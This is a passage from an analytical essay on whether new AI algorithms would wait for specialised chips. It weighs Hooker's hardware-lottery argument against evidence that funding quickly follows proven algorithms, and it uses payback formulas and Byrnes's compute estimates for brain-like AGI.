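Hooker also predicted that the next few generations of chips, or specialised kernels, would correct the bias against unstructured sparsity. Six years later, the best GPU kernels recover only a small part of the possible saving. Cerebras's chips do skip irregular zeros, but customers mostly buy them for their memory speed. Hardware support has therefore taken longer than Hooker expected, even for an idea that hardware designers widely regarded as promising.

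### The reply: money follows a proven winner

The opposing view is that these delays would largely disappear once an algorithm had clearly outperformed its rivals. Investors and large companies would compete to fund it, and the money would bring in engineers and secure factory slots. The history of deep learning partly supports this. After the field had waited decades for proof, networks trained on GPUs made large gains in image recognition in 2011 and 2012. Google decided to build a chip in 2013 and was using TPUs in 2015, about three years after those gains.

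Custom chips for Bitcoin mining were built even faster. Xie and colleagues describe how miners moved from CPUs to GPUs in 2010 and to FPGAs in 2011. In June 2012 Butterfly Labs, a maker of mining equipment, opened orders for machines with custom chips and took more than $250,000 on the first day. Three founders in China started a rival, ASICMINER, in early July and raised about $160,000 from online investors by the end of August. Its chips were mining by mid-February 2013, seven months after the company began. They used an old 130-nanometre process but were 40 times as energy-efficient as a 28-nanometre GPU.

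Butterfly Labs planned to ship its Bitcoin mining machines in November 2012 but needed almost another year to fill its orders, partly because its chips drew four to eight times the expected power. Early funding therefore didn't guarantee early delivery. Bitcoin mining also needs only one short, fixed calculation, and the masks for Butterfly Labs' chip cost about $500,000, roughly a thousandth of what it costs to develop an advanced AI chip today.

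AI companies respond to proven demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, when The Star reported that the company was considering its own chips. Liu later reported in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* that the company had begun early work on them. Yet Anthropic had already been running Claude on Google's and Amazon's custom chips, so it could put off the decision for years. The inventor of an algorithm that no existing chip suits would have more reason to hurry, but probably less money. TYLsemi, a start-up that designs custom AI chips, launched with $43 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding*), less than a tenth of the cost of developing one advanced AI chip.

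Spending more money also can't remove the minimum factory time or the queues for memory and packaging. So the reply is persuasive about how quickly companies would decide to build the chips, but weaker about how quickly they could deploy them.

### Before and after an algorithm proves itself

The two positions mostly concern different algorithms. Some algorithms already beat their rivals on GPUs, as transformers did. Their owners can calculate the payback from a chip using their current computing bill. They can also run the algorithm on GPUs until the chip is ready, so a delay costs them money but doesn't stop them from using it.

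Hooker's argument applies to an algorithm that can't show its worth until a suitable chip exists. No one is running the algorithm yet, so its S is zero, and a backer has to bet on the algorithm as well as the chip. In the $2 billion example, three years of full use would save $4 billion, so a $500 million design would be worth funding only if the backer thought the chance of success was at least 12.5%. For a $140 million design with the same advantage, the required chance falls to 3.5%.

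Most algorithms can have some kind of trial on GPUs, even if it is expensive. Suppose a convincing test would cost C on suitable chips, and the hardware penalty is h. The test costs h × C on GPUs, while building the chip first costs D + C. Building first is cheaper only if:

C > D / (h − 1)

If a chip costs $500 million to design and a test costs three times as much on GPUs as on suitable chips, building the chip first saves money only if the test would cost more than $250 million on the suitable chips. That threshold falls to $56 million if the test costs 10 times as much on GPUs, and to $8.5 million if it costs 60 times as much. A GPU trial can also start immediately, and researchers can stop it early if the results are poor.

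An algorithm would probably stay untested only if it ran very inefficiently on existing chips and its benefits appeared only at large scale. Deep networks met both conditions on the CPUs of the 1990s. Today's largest AI developers can afford much more expensive trials than researchers could then, so fewer good ideas should go untested. But a laboratory may still not spend $500 million testing an idea that looks mediocre in small experiments.

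### What brain-like algorithms would need

Some researchers expect a future AI algorithm to resemble the one the human brain uses, but they disagree about whether it would need new chips. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of such systems, gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming GPU of January 2023 could run an AGI after a few years of work to make the algorithm efficient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system as capable as a brilliant human scientist. Byrnes considers 100 trillion operations per second a very conservative upper limit on the computation required, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 can perform about 83 trillion. If he is right, researchers could show that the algorithm works on ordinary GPUs, and the lack of a special chip would hardly slow its development.

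One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a GPU reaches such speeds only on dense matrix multiplication, while signals between brain cells are very sparse. The figures for sparse kernels suggest that sparsity raises the number of GPUs needed, but not beyond what a small company could afford to rent. At 0.6% of peak, an H100 performs about 6 trillion useful operations per second, so Byrnes's estimate of 100 trillion would take about 17 of them. The number could be higher if memory were the limit, and the estimate covers running the system, not training it.

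*Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, argues that if the brain is close to the physical limits of efficient computing, AGI would have to become "neuromorphic or brain-like", because any other design would be uneconomic. Widespread use would then require brain-like chips, though GPUs might still be good enough for a first demonstration.

Byrnes expects companies to make chips for a successful brain-like algorithm very quickly, but he would be surprised if the chips used spikes. He thinks ordinary digital circuits would be adequate, and engineers already know how to design them.

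The payback formula also gives a reason to doubt that companies would copy the brain's energy efficiency. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of computing, a chip that costs as much as a GPU, runs at the same speed and uses no electricity has a cost advantage of only 1.11. A company would have to spend $5 billion a year on GPUs to recover a $500 million design cost in one year. Energy efficiency is worth more to a company that can't get enough power for its data centres, because it can use the power it saves to run more chips.
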